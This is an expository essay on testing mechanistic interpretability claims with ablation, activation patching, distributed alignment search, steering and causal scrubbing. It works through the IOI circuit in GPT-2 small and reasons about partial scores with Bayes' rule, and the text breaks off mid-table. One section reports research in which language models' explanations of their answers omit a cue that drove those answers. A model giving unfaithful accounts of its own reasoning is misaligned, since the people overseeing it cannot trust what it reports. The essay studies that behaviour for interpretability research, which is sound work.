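# Can interventions that only partly explain a model still raise confidence in interpretability results?

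## Interventions on a model and the ways an explanation can be partial

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define mechanistic interpretability as the study of a neural network's internal computations in relation to its behaviour, and contrast it with behavioural testing, which treats the network as a black box. Researchers can read every number inside a network, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, grant that those numbers already account for everything it does. But a list of several million multiplications is no use to a person, so researchers want a short description that people can follow and that is also true of the network. Geiger and colleagues warn against "just-so" stories that have no connection with the network's workings.

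Researchers test descriptions of how a model works by intervening on it. They change some of its internal numbers while it runs and observe how the output changes. A true description should predict that change. In practice, the prediction is nearly always only roughly right, and part of the behaviour, some inputs or some components remain unexplained. Whether such a result should raise confidence in the description depends on what the researchers changed and in what sense the explanation is partial.

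### The parts of a language model

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long vector of numbers. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Every component reads from it and writes to it.

Two kinds of component write to the residual stream. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. It gives each earlier token a weight (the "attention") and copies information from the tokens with high weights. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a block of simple units called neurons that transforms the information at each position separately. A component's activations are the numbers it produces on a particular input. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into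 logits, one score for each possible next token, and a higher logit means a more probable token.

A mechanistic hypothesis is a claim about which of these parts produce a behaviour and what each computes. A circuit is the first part of that claim, the subset of components and connections that a researcher proposes as responsible for the behaviour. Someone can pick out the right heads but misdescribe what they do.

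### The indirect object identification circuit

The best-known worked example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). It studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, on a narrow task called indirect object identification (IOI). Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues scored the model by subtracting the logit of the wrong name from the logit of the right one. This difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such prompts, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) ran the same model on the task and got 79.7 per cent accuracy. The two percentages need not conflict, since "Mary" can have a higher logit than "John" without being the model's top choice.

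A simple algorithm solves the task by finding all the names so far, discarding any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 attention heads, in seven groups, carry out this algorithm.

| Group | Heads | Claimed role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Detect that "John" has occurred before and pass on where |
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy each name to the position just after it |
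| Induction heads | 4 | Use those copies to detect the repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Write against the correct name, lowering the model's confidence |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over the copying when the name movers fail |

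The circuit makes up 1.1 per cent of the model's head-and-position pairs when each head is counted only at the token positions where it matters.

### Ablation and activation patching

In ablation, the crudest intervention, the researcher overwrites a component's activation with something uninformative to see whether the behaviour survives. If the behaviour breaks down, the component was necessary for it, at least on those inputs. Zero is the simplest replacement, but it is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on a signal's average level even when its content is irrelevant to the task. Zeros can also produce off-distribution activations, which are internal states the model would not reach on ordinary inputs. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for analysing reward models, treats this problem as inherent in zero ablation.

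Wang and colleagues instead replaced each ablated activation with its mean over a second set of prompts. These had the same grammar but used three unrelated names, so that no name repeated and no answer was correct. The mean keeps information the prompts share, such as where a name appears, and removes information that varies between them, such as which name it is. Averaging over the original IOI prompts would have removed too little, because every one of them contains a repeated name and the mean would have kept the information that a name was repeated.

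Activation patching, described in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), replaces an activation with one from a real run on another input. Suppose a researcher wants to know where a model handles the landmark in "The Colosseum is in". She runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. Then she runs it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one activation with the saved one, and measures how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". She repeats this for every component of interest. Both prompts are English sentences about where a building stands, so patching doesn't pick out components that track only the language or the sentence type. An ablation would disrupt those components too.

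The result of copying activations can depend on the direction. Denoising copies activations from a clean run, where the behaviour occurs, into a corrupted run, where it does not, to test which activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies them from the corrupted run into the clean one to test which are necessary to keep it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with a toy case. Suppose a component C produces the right output only if both A and B send it correct signals. Denoising A alone does not restore the output, since B is still corrupted, but noising either one breaks it. If C needs only one of the two, noising A alone does not break the output, because B still sends a correct signal, and denoising either one restores it. Real models contain both arrangements. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell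 by only 5 per cent, because the backup heads compensated.

Path patching is a narrower version of activation patching in which the copied activation reaches only one chosen target later in the model. Wang and colleagues used it to find most of the circuit, working backwards from the output. Patching three heads in the last layers along their direct paths to the logits caused a large drop in the logit difference, so they called these heads name movers. They then looked for the heads that influence the name movers, and so on back through the model.

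### Interchange interventions, DAS and steering

Necessity and sufficiency concern where a computation happens. To test what a component computes, a researcher needs a hypothesis that predicts a specific output under a specific swap. An interchange intervention is a patch with such a prediction attached. (Many writers, Heimersheim and Nanda among them, use the term for any activation patch.)

The Stanford AI Lab illustrates the idea on its blog with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network sums the first two numbers, stores the result in some internal unit, and then adds the third. Given 1, 3 and 5, it should hold 4 in that unit and output 9. Given 4, 5 and 6, it should hold 9 and output 15. If the unit does store the partial sum, copying its activation from the second run into the first should make the network output 9 + 5 = 14, which is not the answer to either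 original input. Each such swap is one test of the hypothesis, and the interchange intervention accuracy is the share of all swaps that produce the predicted output.

A swap can fail merely because the researcher divided the hidden representation along the wrong axes. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, construct a tiny network that decides whether two inputs are both true. Its weights rotate the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, so each of its two hidden neurons carries a mixture of both. The network solves the task perfectly, but swapping one neuron gives wrong answers. If the researcher instead rotates the hidden vector back by 20 degrees, swaps one coordinate, and rotates the vector forward again, every swap works.

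Distributed alignment search (DAS) automates the search for such a rotation. The researcher freezes the network and uses gradient descent to learn a rotation under which swaps change the output as they would in the hypothesised algorithm. Swaps don't change the part of the rotated space that matches no variable of the algorithm, which *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes as a separate subspace for functionally irrelevant activity. On a task that asks whether the objects are equal in both of two pairs or unequal in both, Geiger and colleagues got an accuracy of at most 0.60 by trying groups of whole neurons, and up to 1.00 with DAS.

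Steering does without the second run. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes how a researcher chooses a concept, computes a vector for it (usually by subtracting the activations on one set of prompts from those on a contrasting set), and adds that vector to the residual stream while the model generates text. A successful result shows that adding the vector is sufficient to shift the behaviour, but not whether the model relies on that direction without the intervention. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that the effect of a fixed vector also varies with the model's state when it is added and with the computation that follows.

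### How the circuit scored

Wang and colleagues tested their 26 heads in three ways. F(M) is the average logit difference of the full model, and F(C) is the same average when every attention head outside the circuit C is mean-ablated.

A circuit is faithful if, on its own, it performs like the full model. Wang and colleagues score faithfulness by the gap |F(M) − F(C)|, so a lower score is better. The gap was 0.46 and the full model's performance was 3.56, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of that performance after the ablation.

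This test can miss redundant mechanisms. If a model runs two identical mechanisms in parallel and either is enough, a circuit that contains only one of them scores perfectly. The completeness criterion is meant to catch this by requiring the circuit and the model to perform alike after any set of heads K is removed from both. Testing every possible K would take far too long. Random sets and whole groups of heads produced small gaps in performance between the circuit and the model, but when Wang and colleagues built K one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, which is 87 per cent of the original logit difference (the circuit also keeps 87 per cent of the model's performance, but this is a coincidence). The sets that produced large gaps mixed heads from different groups, and nobody could say what those heads had in common.

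Minimality, by contrast, tests whether each head in the circuit is needed. For every head, there should be some set K of other heads such that removing the head after K has been removed changes the score. All 26 heads passed, with effects of at least 1 per cent of the original logit difference, but the size of the effect varied widely. In the paper's figures, it is about 37 per cent for one duplicate token head and barely 1 per cent for two of the backup heads.

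For comparison, they also scored a naive circuit that leaves out the backup heads, the negative heads and some others. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, yet random knockouts showed that it was incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that someone who finds half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones may appear to have recovered everything.

### Three senses of "partly explains"

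An explanation is partial in the plainest sense when it scores below 100 per cent, like the 87 above. Interchange intervention accuracy and causal scrubbing, a stricter patching test for whole hypotheses, both produce such scores. Researchers generally don't expect perfect ones. Geiger and colleagues use a graded measure because they consider perfect matches unlikely for networks trained on complex real tasks. Heimersheim and Nanda would rather recover 80 per cent of the performance from 1 per cent of the components than 90 per cent from 10 per cent.

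An explanation can also be partial because it holds on only some inputs. An average of 87 per cent could mean that every prompt loses a little, or that most prompts lose nothing and a few fail badly. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) compared the IOI circuit's output with the full model's on a million pairs of inputs and examined the worst cases. Their severity varied considerably with the object and place mentioned in the sentence, though the three-step algorithm uses neither. The problem is more severe with steering. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites work by Tan and colleagues in which a vector that worked on some inputs had a weaker effect, no effect or even the opposite effect on others.

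Wang and colleagues tested the limits of their own explanation. If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, then repeating the other name as well should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. With an extra mention of John instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent. This supports the hypothesis, which predicted a failure that accuracy figures alone would not have suggested. But on these prompts the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary", which the original analysis does not cover.

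The last way an explanation can be partial is that some parts of the model stay unexplained however good the score is. In the IOI work these are mainly the MLPs. Wang and colleagues never ablated them when they tested the circuit, so the 87 per cent is the score for 26 heads plus every MLP in the model. Most MLP layers look dispensable when ablated one at a time, but ablating all of them after the first layer lowers the logit difference to −1.1, so the model favours the wrong name.

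There can be a leftover inside an explained part too. To find out what the S-inhibition heads write, Wang and colleagues patched in their outputs from prompts with altered names or name orders, and they summarised the results in a formula:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token

Here "position" is 1 if the signal about where John first appeared is intact and −1 if it is inverted. "Token" is 1, 0 or −1 according to whether the signal about the name itself is intact, random or inverted. The formula's average error is 7 per cent of the baseline. The paper leaves open how the heads encode the position.

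### Incomplete, or wrong?

Any of the three kinds of shortfall could mean that the hypothesis is correct but incomplete, and more work would fill in the rest. It could also mean that the hypothesis is wrong and the intervention partly worked for some other reason.

A later result on the IOI circuit is hard to classify. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested the circuit on two prompt variants that the three-step algorithm, as originally described, should be unable to solve. The circuit still solved them, and did much better than the full model, whose performance dropped. Most of its heads behaved almost exactly as they do on ordinary IOI prompts. A defender of the hypothesis can say that these are the right heads and that the description of their algorithm is incomplete. A critic can say that the heads must be running a different algorithm.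 The result supports the choice of heads but counts against the original account of what they compute.

A better score would not have settled the matter. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), which asks whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable (whether the evidence can single out one of them), explains that interchange intervention accuracy is perfect when all the interventions have the same effect in the algorithm and in the network. Geiger and colleagues reached that perfect score with a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. DAS had found what looked like a variable for "this word entails that word", as "dog" entails "mammal". But they could split it almost perfectly into two records, one of each word's identity. At that point, the network was storing the two words and had not yet computed the relation between them.

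A poor score does not refute a hypothesis either. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists reasons a patch may have less effect than expected even when the hypothesis is right: the clean activation may clash with the corrupted context around it, redundant circuits may exist, or the behaviour may depend on a subspace that no single activation vector captures. Barez and colleagues count incompleteness among the field's basic limits because an analysis can identify a real causal pathway and miss others, which makes it hard to tell whether that pathway suffices for the behaviour or is one of several that produce it together. The 13 per cent that the IOI circuit fails to recover could be due to a missing pathway, or the model may not run the proposed algorithm at all, and we can't tell which from the number alone.

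## Stating the claim, and why an incomplete result can support it

A score like the IOI circuit's 87 per cent can be evidence for a hypothesis even though it does not settle whether the hypothesis is incomplete or wrong. A result supports a hypothesis when it is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, and an imperfect result can meet that condition. But we have to be able to estimate, at least roughly, how probable the result would be in each case, and we can't do that if the hypothesis is vague.

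### The odds form of Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a result should change someone's confidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20 per cent corresponds to odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The rule is then:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = P(result, if the hypothesis is true) / P(result, if it is false)

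Confidence rises if the ratio is above 1, falls if it is below 1, and stays the same if it equals 1. The probability is the odds divided by the odds plus one.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that one attention head supplies the information behind some behaviour. Before testing, she decides to count a patch of that head as a success if it restores at least 60 per cent of the behaviour. She puts the probability of success at 0.7 if she is right, and no higher because other heads may also supply some of the information. If she is wrong, she puts it at 0.2. The patch succeeds. The likelihood ratio is 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5, so the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.875, and her confidence rises to about 47 per cent.

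Now suppose that patching almost any late head in this model restores that much of the behaviour, so that a success has probability 0.6 even if she is wrong. The ratio falls to 1.17 and her confidence reaches only about 23 per cent, so the same score is hardly evidence for her claim.

| P(success) if she is right | P(success) if she is wrong | Confidence after a success | Confidence after a failure |
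|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 47% | 9% |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 23% | 16% |

The last column comes from the same formula, with the probabilities of failure in place of those of success. An outcome should raise her confidence only if another outcome would have lowered it, and a test that could have raised it a lot could also have lowered it a lot.

Restoring 60 per cent of the behaviour by patching a single head can be better evidence than restoring all of it by patching a whole layer. Suppose she copies the whole residual stream at one layer, at every token position, from the clean run into the corrupted one. Everything after that layer then runs exactly as in the clean run, so the behaviour returns in full whatever the head she is testing does. This result has probability 1 whether she is right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the result is no evidence either way.

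### How probable the result is if the hypothesis is false

The second probability is harder to estimate, because a hypothesis can be false in many ways. Suppose there are two in the invented example. The head may be irrelevant, in which case the patch succeeds with probability 0.05, or it may help with nearly everything the model writes, in which case the patch succeeds with probability 0.65. If the researcher gives the first possibility three quarters of the weight, the average is 0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.65 = 0.2. If she gives the second eleven twelfths, the average is 0.6. The whole difference between 47 and 23 per cent therefore comes from the weight she gives one rival explanation. She can learn more about that explanation by patching heads she has no theory about.

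*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a similar check on whole methods. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed a dead salmon in an MRI scanner photographs of people in social situations. Because they ran a standard analysis without correcting for the number of comparisons, some of the salmon's brain regions appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The equivalent in interpretability is to run the full analysis on a network with random weights, which cannot contain the mechanism in question, and see whether it still produces an explanation.

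*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a test on 300 sentences from film reviews, using a version of Google's language model BERT with random weights. Some summaries of the activations still correlated with whether a sentence was positive or negative, and a probe, a small classifier trained on activations, did better than guessing. Correcting for multiple comparisons should remove the correlations. Effects that are large relative to chance but no larger than those in a randomised network are harder to deal with. In the odds formula, a randomised network gives a rough estimate of how probable the result is under one rival explanation, though the paper calls beating it a low bar.

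### Fixing the claim before the test

The likelihood ratio also depends on what the researcher would have reported if the test had come out differently. Suppose she patches ten heads and now hypothesizes only that one of them supplies the information. If she is wrong, each patch still has a 0.2 chance of success. Assuming the patches are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 0.89. If she is right, that chance is 0.96, so the ratio is 1.08. Learning only that "a head restored over 60 per cent" should raise anyone's confidence in her hypothesis from 20 to 21 per cent.

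*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) notes that automated circuit discovery methods often scan many candidates and refine the hypothesis as they go, so an estimate from a fixed sample can mislead. Its remedy is an uncertainty estimate that stays valid however often the researcher looks at the data. A simpler remedy is to write down the claim and the criterion for success before testing the claim on fresh inputs.

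The claim has to be specific. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) includes instructions for a language model that proposes explanations of circuit components. According to these instructions, a good hypothesis specifies what the component computes, which input positions or tokens it operates on, and what it contributes downstream. If earlier hypotheses failed, the new one must address why. For the IOI circuit's name movers, one such hypothesis is that these heads attend from the last token to the name that occurs only once and raise that name's logit. This is specific enough to work out which results would count against it, whereas "the name movers are important for IOI" rules out very little.

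Vague or mismatched claims also make papers hard to compare. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly correct, but that differences in method had made them impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues want auditors to trace every claim to the experiments, assumptions and other claims it depends on.

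### What a partial result can be evidence for

Three claims often follow from the same experiment in a paper's prose, though they need different evidence.

| Claim | Partial result that bears on it | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| This part affects the output | Ablating or patching the part reliably shifts the output, even slightly | What information the part carries |
| This part carries variable X | Most swaps change the output as the other run's value of X implies | How the model computes X and what else the part carries |
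| The model runs algorithm A | Most intermediate values match the algorithm's, at each step and over the whole sequence | Untested inputs, and other algorithms with the same intermediate values |

A partial result is enough to show that a part of a model affects the output. If ablating a head lowers the logit difference by 10 per cent on the tested prompts, and that drop is larger than noise, then the head affects the output on those prompts. The remaining 90 per cent doesn't count against this claim, because a head can affect the output without accounting for all of it.

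The same 10 per cent is poor evidence that the head carries variable X. We would be about as likely to see it if the head carried some other variable or helped the model write fluent text of any kind. An interchange intervention gives stronger evidence because it tests a prediction about a particular output. In the network that adds three numbers, few rival explanations would also predict the answer 14. Even if the swaps gave the predicted number only 70 per cent of the time, that would be strong evidence that the unit carries the partial sum, at least on some inputs.

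"The model runs algorithm A" is a claim about many parts and how they fit together. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) set out how to validate such a claim. They split the network and the proposed algorithm into matching steps. One function translates the network's activations into the algorithm's values, and another translates them back. They check each step separately and each sequence of steps from the input onwards. Each check has two versions. One compares internal values, and the other puts the algorithm's value into the network and compares the final output.

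They require the interpretation to agree with the model with a probability of at least 1 − ε, because requiring agreement on every input would be "much too strong in practice". They estimate the error rate ε from the share of test inputs on which the two disagree. One of their cases is a two-layer transformer that judges whether a logical formula with up to five variables can be satisfied by any assignment of true and false to those variables. They propose that the first layer parses the formula into clauses and the second tries the possible assignments, of which there are at most 32.

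Good scores on individual steps do not guarantee a good score for the whole algorithm. If each of 20 steps disagrees with the network on 5 per cent of inputs, then in the worst case, where each step fails on different inputs, the algorithm could be wrong on every input. Palumbo and colleagues observe that a well-known analysis of a network trained on modular addition presented evidence about individual steps but none about accumulated error.

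If a model runs algorithm A and a given part holds variable X in that algorithm, then the part carries X, and if the model uses X to produce its answer, the part also affects the output. Confidence in the algorithm therefore cannot rationally exceed confidence in any claim it implies. A single successful patch may make us nearly certain that a head matters while the proposed algorithm remains improbable.

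### Claim language and undisclosed assumptions

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tried to measure how often claims in interpretability papers go beyond what the methods can support. They used the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, in which evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. The lowest of the three rungs covers associations, such as "refusal is decodable from this layer". The middle one covers the effects of interventions, such as "changing this layer changes how often the model refuses". The top one covers counterfactuals about a single case, such as "on this prompt, the model would have refused if this activation had been different".

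Their pilot study covered 50 papers and 186 claims. It assigned a rung to each claim's method and another to its wording. Probing was at the bottom, and ablation, patching, steering and DAS were in the middle. Verbs such as "encodes" and "computes" were at the top, as was "the circuit", because the definite article implies that there is no other. Of the 185 claims with a valid score, 53.5 per cent used wording from a higher rung than the method. The gap was one rung for 41.1 per cent of claims, typically because they described a patching result in language that implied a unique mechanism, and two rungs for 12.4 per cent. The rate was about 53 per cent both in abstracts and elsewhere, so the brevity of abstracts does not explain the mismatch.

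The "about half" figure is uncertain, however. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the annotations under human oversight. When seven models repeated the classification from a fixed prompt, the share of claims classed as overstated ranged from 34 to 66 per cent, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 42. The coding rules treated "may encode" as "encodes". Leaving out the gaps that rested only on conventional phrasing lowered the original figure to 47 per cent. The central example is also classified inconsistently, since the coding rules put "encodes" on the top rung, but the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to other researchers classes "X encodes Y" as an association.

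The study is stronger evidence that the field's vocabulary is ambiguous than that the field's results are wrong. Joshi and colleagues ask readers not to cite the rate as a reason to distrust the findings. Several groups had independently replicated the results of one of the strongly worded papers they used to calibrate the coding.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position* (both are position papers, hence the titles), look at assumptions instead of verbs. A causal claim follows from an experiment only under certain conditions, which they call identification assumptions. For activation patching they list three:

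- The components in question account for all the causal pathways.
- The patch does not activate a parallel circuit that is normally dormant.
- The metric captures the behaviour that the claim is about.

Lin and Liu audited ten prominent papers. None had a section stating its identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them informally. Five papers used a validation metric, such as faithfulness, in place of an argument that the mechanism was the cause, and three more partly did so. The other two, which kept the metric separate from the causal argument, were mainly about the failure of such metrics. They chose the papers deliberately and used a single coder, so they make no claim about how common the problem is.

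They then extended the audit to 30 papers with two human coders. Again no paper had a dedicated section, and a metric replaced the argument in 19 or 26 papers, depending on how they resolved disagreements. But these coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. Abstracts rarely include a numbered list of assumptions, so a count of zero was nearly certain whatever the papers contained. The zero is therefore very weak evidence, by the same reasoning that applies to a patch. The audit of ten papers is more informative because its coder also searched the main text.

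Lin and Liu record no falsification test for the IOI paper, which seems harsh. Wang and colleagues ran a completeness test, which checks whether the circuit covers all the pathways, and the circuit failed it. However, Wang and colleagues don't say that their causal claim depends on the result.

Lin and Liu propose disclosure as a remedy. A paper would state in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim, name the strategy that supports the claim, and list its numbered assumptions with the evidence for each. For every core assumption, it would provide a test, an analysis of what happens if the assumption fails, or a description of a finding that would count against it. It would also discuss how its conclusions would change if the assumption failed. Lin and Liu concede that such sections could become boilerplate. But the list would help readers judge a partial result, because each assumption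 that might fail is a way the result could occur even though the claim is false.

### Asking what would falsify the claim

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, turns this concern into a testing procedure. He asks whether a language model uses whatever caused its answer when it explains that answer. He gives models multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying that an expert chose a particular wrong option. In his three main models, this cue raises the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, and the explanations rarely mention it. The cue may still influence the computation that produces the explanation.

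The standard requires a control for every favourable number. The control should go through the same procedure as the real test and resemble it as closely as possible, but carry no information about the variable in question. The evidence for the claim is how far the real result exceeds the control's.

One experiment copied activations from the run in which a model answered into the run in which it explained its answer. This moved the explanation's next-token probabilities by 0.194 on Eftekharizadeh's scale. Copying activations from a run with a cue for a different option moved them almost as much, by 0.189. So the patched components affect the output, but the result is no evidence that they carry the cue.

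In Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, Eftekharizadeh found a direction in the activations from which he could reconstruct the difference between cues with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Erasing it had a reliable effect, but one only 0.28 per cent as large as the effect of changing the cue. The effect was larger than that of a random direction with similar geometry. Many researchers would have stopped there, but he also ran the same fitting procedure on scrambled cue labels. The resulting direction, which should contain no information about the cue, reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect. His rule required less than 50 per cent, so the claim failed.

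He had set that rule, like all the others, before looking at the test data. Another model, Llama-3.2-1B, shows why this matters. Erasing its cue direction had an effect distinguishable from zero on the items he used to settle the design, but not on the held-out test items. The model did pass a different test, in which he replaced the activation along the direction instead of erasing it. But the real edits in that test were about three to twelve times as large as the control edits, so he does not treat the pass as clean evidence.

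In the odds formula, the scrambled-label control shows what to expect if the claim is false. Eftekharizadeh uses a pass mark and treats a failure as only "not established", whereas Bayes' rule is graded, so a failure should lower confidence at least a little. The size of the drop depends on how likely a pass was in the first place. If a test would succeed with probability 0.3 when the claim is true and 0.05 when it is false, a failure lowers confidence in the claim from 20 per cent to about 16. Eftekharizadeh's tests each looked at one place in the model for a tiny effect, so "not established" is a fair summary. But a pass mark does discard some information. If the control reproduces 70 per cent of an effect, the remaining 30 per cent may still be weak evidence for the claim.

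### "Validation is not identification"

Lin and Liu's main objection is to the way researchers read scores. A high faithfulness score or interchange accuracy shows that an explanation fits the model, but not that the proposed mechanism, rather than some other one, causes the behaviour. If a rival explanation is equally likely to produce the same score, the likelihood ratio between the two is 1, and raising the score from 87 to 99 per cent doesn't help distinguish them. This is a serious problem in practice because even very small networks can have many incompatible explanations that fit perfectly.

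A result can raise confidence in a hypothesis without singling it out. Suppose a hypothesis has a probability of 20 per cent, a rival that makes identical predictions has 10, and all other explanations together have 70. A researcher then observes a result that has probability 0.7 under the hypothesis and its rival, but 0.1 under the other explanations. The hypothesis rises to 50 per cent and the rival to 25, while the other explanations fall to 25. The result doesn't help distinguish the hypothesis from its rival, but it more than doubles confidence in the hypothesis by making the other explanations less likely.

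The objection still matters, because this kind of test can raise confidence only so far. In this example, the hypothesis stays exactly twice as probable as its rival however often the researcher repeats the test, so its probability can never exceed two thirds. Raising it further requires a test for which the two hypotheses predict different results.

Whether the limit matters depends on what the explanation is for, since different uses need different degrees of precision, as Joshi and colleagues suggest. Someone who wants to steer a model may need only the subspace that holds a concept, and can ignore rival accounts of the individual directions inside it, while editing one piece of knowledge requires the individual elements. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* describes a more radical reply, that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control a model, and need not be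 unique. Defenders of DAS made this argument when critics said that its interventions might work through dormant pathways.

Joshi and colleagues object that success on a test task is weak evidence about other tasks unless it rules out explanations that would pass the test and fail later. They point to edits of a model's knowledge that stop working when someone paraphrases the question, and to probes that fail on new kinds of data. Two hypotheses with the same predictions for every tested prompt may still differ on the inputs that someone monitoring a deployed model cares about.

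## Reading a score below 100 per cent

A score such as 87 per cent is a ratio, and the researcher chooses both what to measure and which result counts as zero. Different defensible choices can make the same experiment look like a success or a failure, so readers need to know what was chosen before they can judge how probable the score would be if the hypothesis were false.

### What counts as zero

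Most of these scores have the same form:

normalised score = (result under the intervention − baseline) / (result for the intact model − baseline)

The "result" is any measure of the behaviour, such as the logit difference in the IOI task. For a normalised faithfulness score, the intervention ablates everything outside the circuit, and the baseline is usually the result after ablating the circuit as well. For activation patching, *Certified Interventional Fidelity* uses the corrupted run as the baseline. A score of 0 then means the patch restored none of the clean run's behaviour, and 1 means it restored all of it.

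The IOI circuit's 87 per cent is its logit difference of 3.10 divided by the full model's 3.56, which is the formula with a baseline of zero. Zero is a natural baseline because it means that the model gives the two names equal logits. But suppose a researcher reached the same 3.10 by patching activations into a corrupted prompt with the two names swapped. The baseline would then be the corrupted run's logit difference, about −3.56, and the score would be 6.66 / 7.12, or 94 per cent. On this scale, a model with a logit difference of zero would count as recovering 50 per cent of the behaviour.

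Scores from different interventions are even harder to compare. In the IOI experiments of *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, restoring only the three name movers recovered 96 per cent of the clean behaviour on average. Wang and colleagues' 26 heads scored 87 per cent on a faithfulness test, but that doesn't mean the three heads explain more. In the patching test, the rest of the model keeps running and can contribute whatever the clean and corrupted prompts have in common, whereas the faithfulness test removes the prompt-specific information from every head outside the circuit.

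### Causal scrubbing step by step

A hypothesis about a mechanism implies that many differences between inputs don't matter to a given component. If a component only checks whether a number is greater than 3, replacing its activation for 8 with its activation for 5 shouldn't affect how well the model works. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues use this idea to test a whole hypothesis at once, by making every kind of swap it permits and checking whether the model still works.

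Their example is a model that takes three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B checks whether the second is, and D checks whether at least one of the two is. Under the same hypothesis, the third number and another component, C, don't matter.

1. The researcher draws the model as a graph of computations and the hypothesis as a smaller graph, and matches each node of the hypothesis to a node of the model.
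2. She gives every path through the model its own copy of the input, so that A and B can run on different inputs.
3. She picks a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7).
4. She works backwards from the output. For D she draws a random input that gives the same answer to "is at least one greater than 3?", such as (8, 0, 4). For A she draws one that agrees with (8, 0, 4) about the first number, such as (4, 9, 1), and for B one that agrees about the second, such as (2, 1, 9).
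5. For everything that supposedly doesn't matter, such as C, she draws any input at all.
6. She runs the model on this patchwork and compares its output with the correct answer for the reference input.

She repeats this many times and averages the loss, which is the penalty for wrong or unconfident answers. If the hypothesis is right, the average should hardly change, because A still reports "yes", B reports "no", and D still concludes that at least one number is greater than 3. (The swapped-in activations come from real inputs and are not zeros or averages, a choice that itself affects scores.)

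Chan and colleagues report the result as the percentage of loss recovered:

loss recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − model's loss)

The scrubbed loss is the average from the procedure above. The shuffled loss is the model's loss when the researcher pairs its outputs with the correct answers at random. *Causal scrubbing* justifies this baseline in its appendix on the grounds that the goal is to explain why the model makes the guesses it makes. Someone with no idea could propose that the model's outputs are unrelated to its inputs, and would then expect exactly the shuffled loss. The paper also warns that the percentage can be negative or exceed 100, and that it is an aid for comparing losses and "not very meaningful as a fraction".

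### The bracket classifier

Chan and colleagues' first case was a three-layer transformer that judges whether a string of up to 40 brackets is balanced. It is almost never wrong on random strings. They hypothesised that it reads from right to left, adding one for each closing bracket and subtracting one for each opening bracket. A string passes the count test if the total is zero at the left end, and passes the horizon test if the total never drops below zero. A balanced string passes both, while ")(" passes only the count test.

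In the first version of their hypothesis, two attention heads carry the result of the count test and a third carries the result of the horizon test. To scrub the model, they replaced the outputs of the first two heads with outputs from random strings that agreed with the reference string on the count test. They did the same for the third head with the horizon test, and ran everything else on an unrelated string.

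| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the intact model) | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| None (shuffled labels) | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |
| Two heads for the count test, one for the horizon test | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The same, but the count heads also check that the first bracket is open | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Also says how the count heads get their information | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
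| Instead says how the horizon head gets its information | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Says both | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

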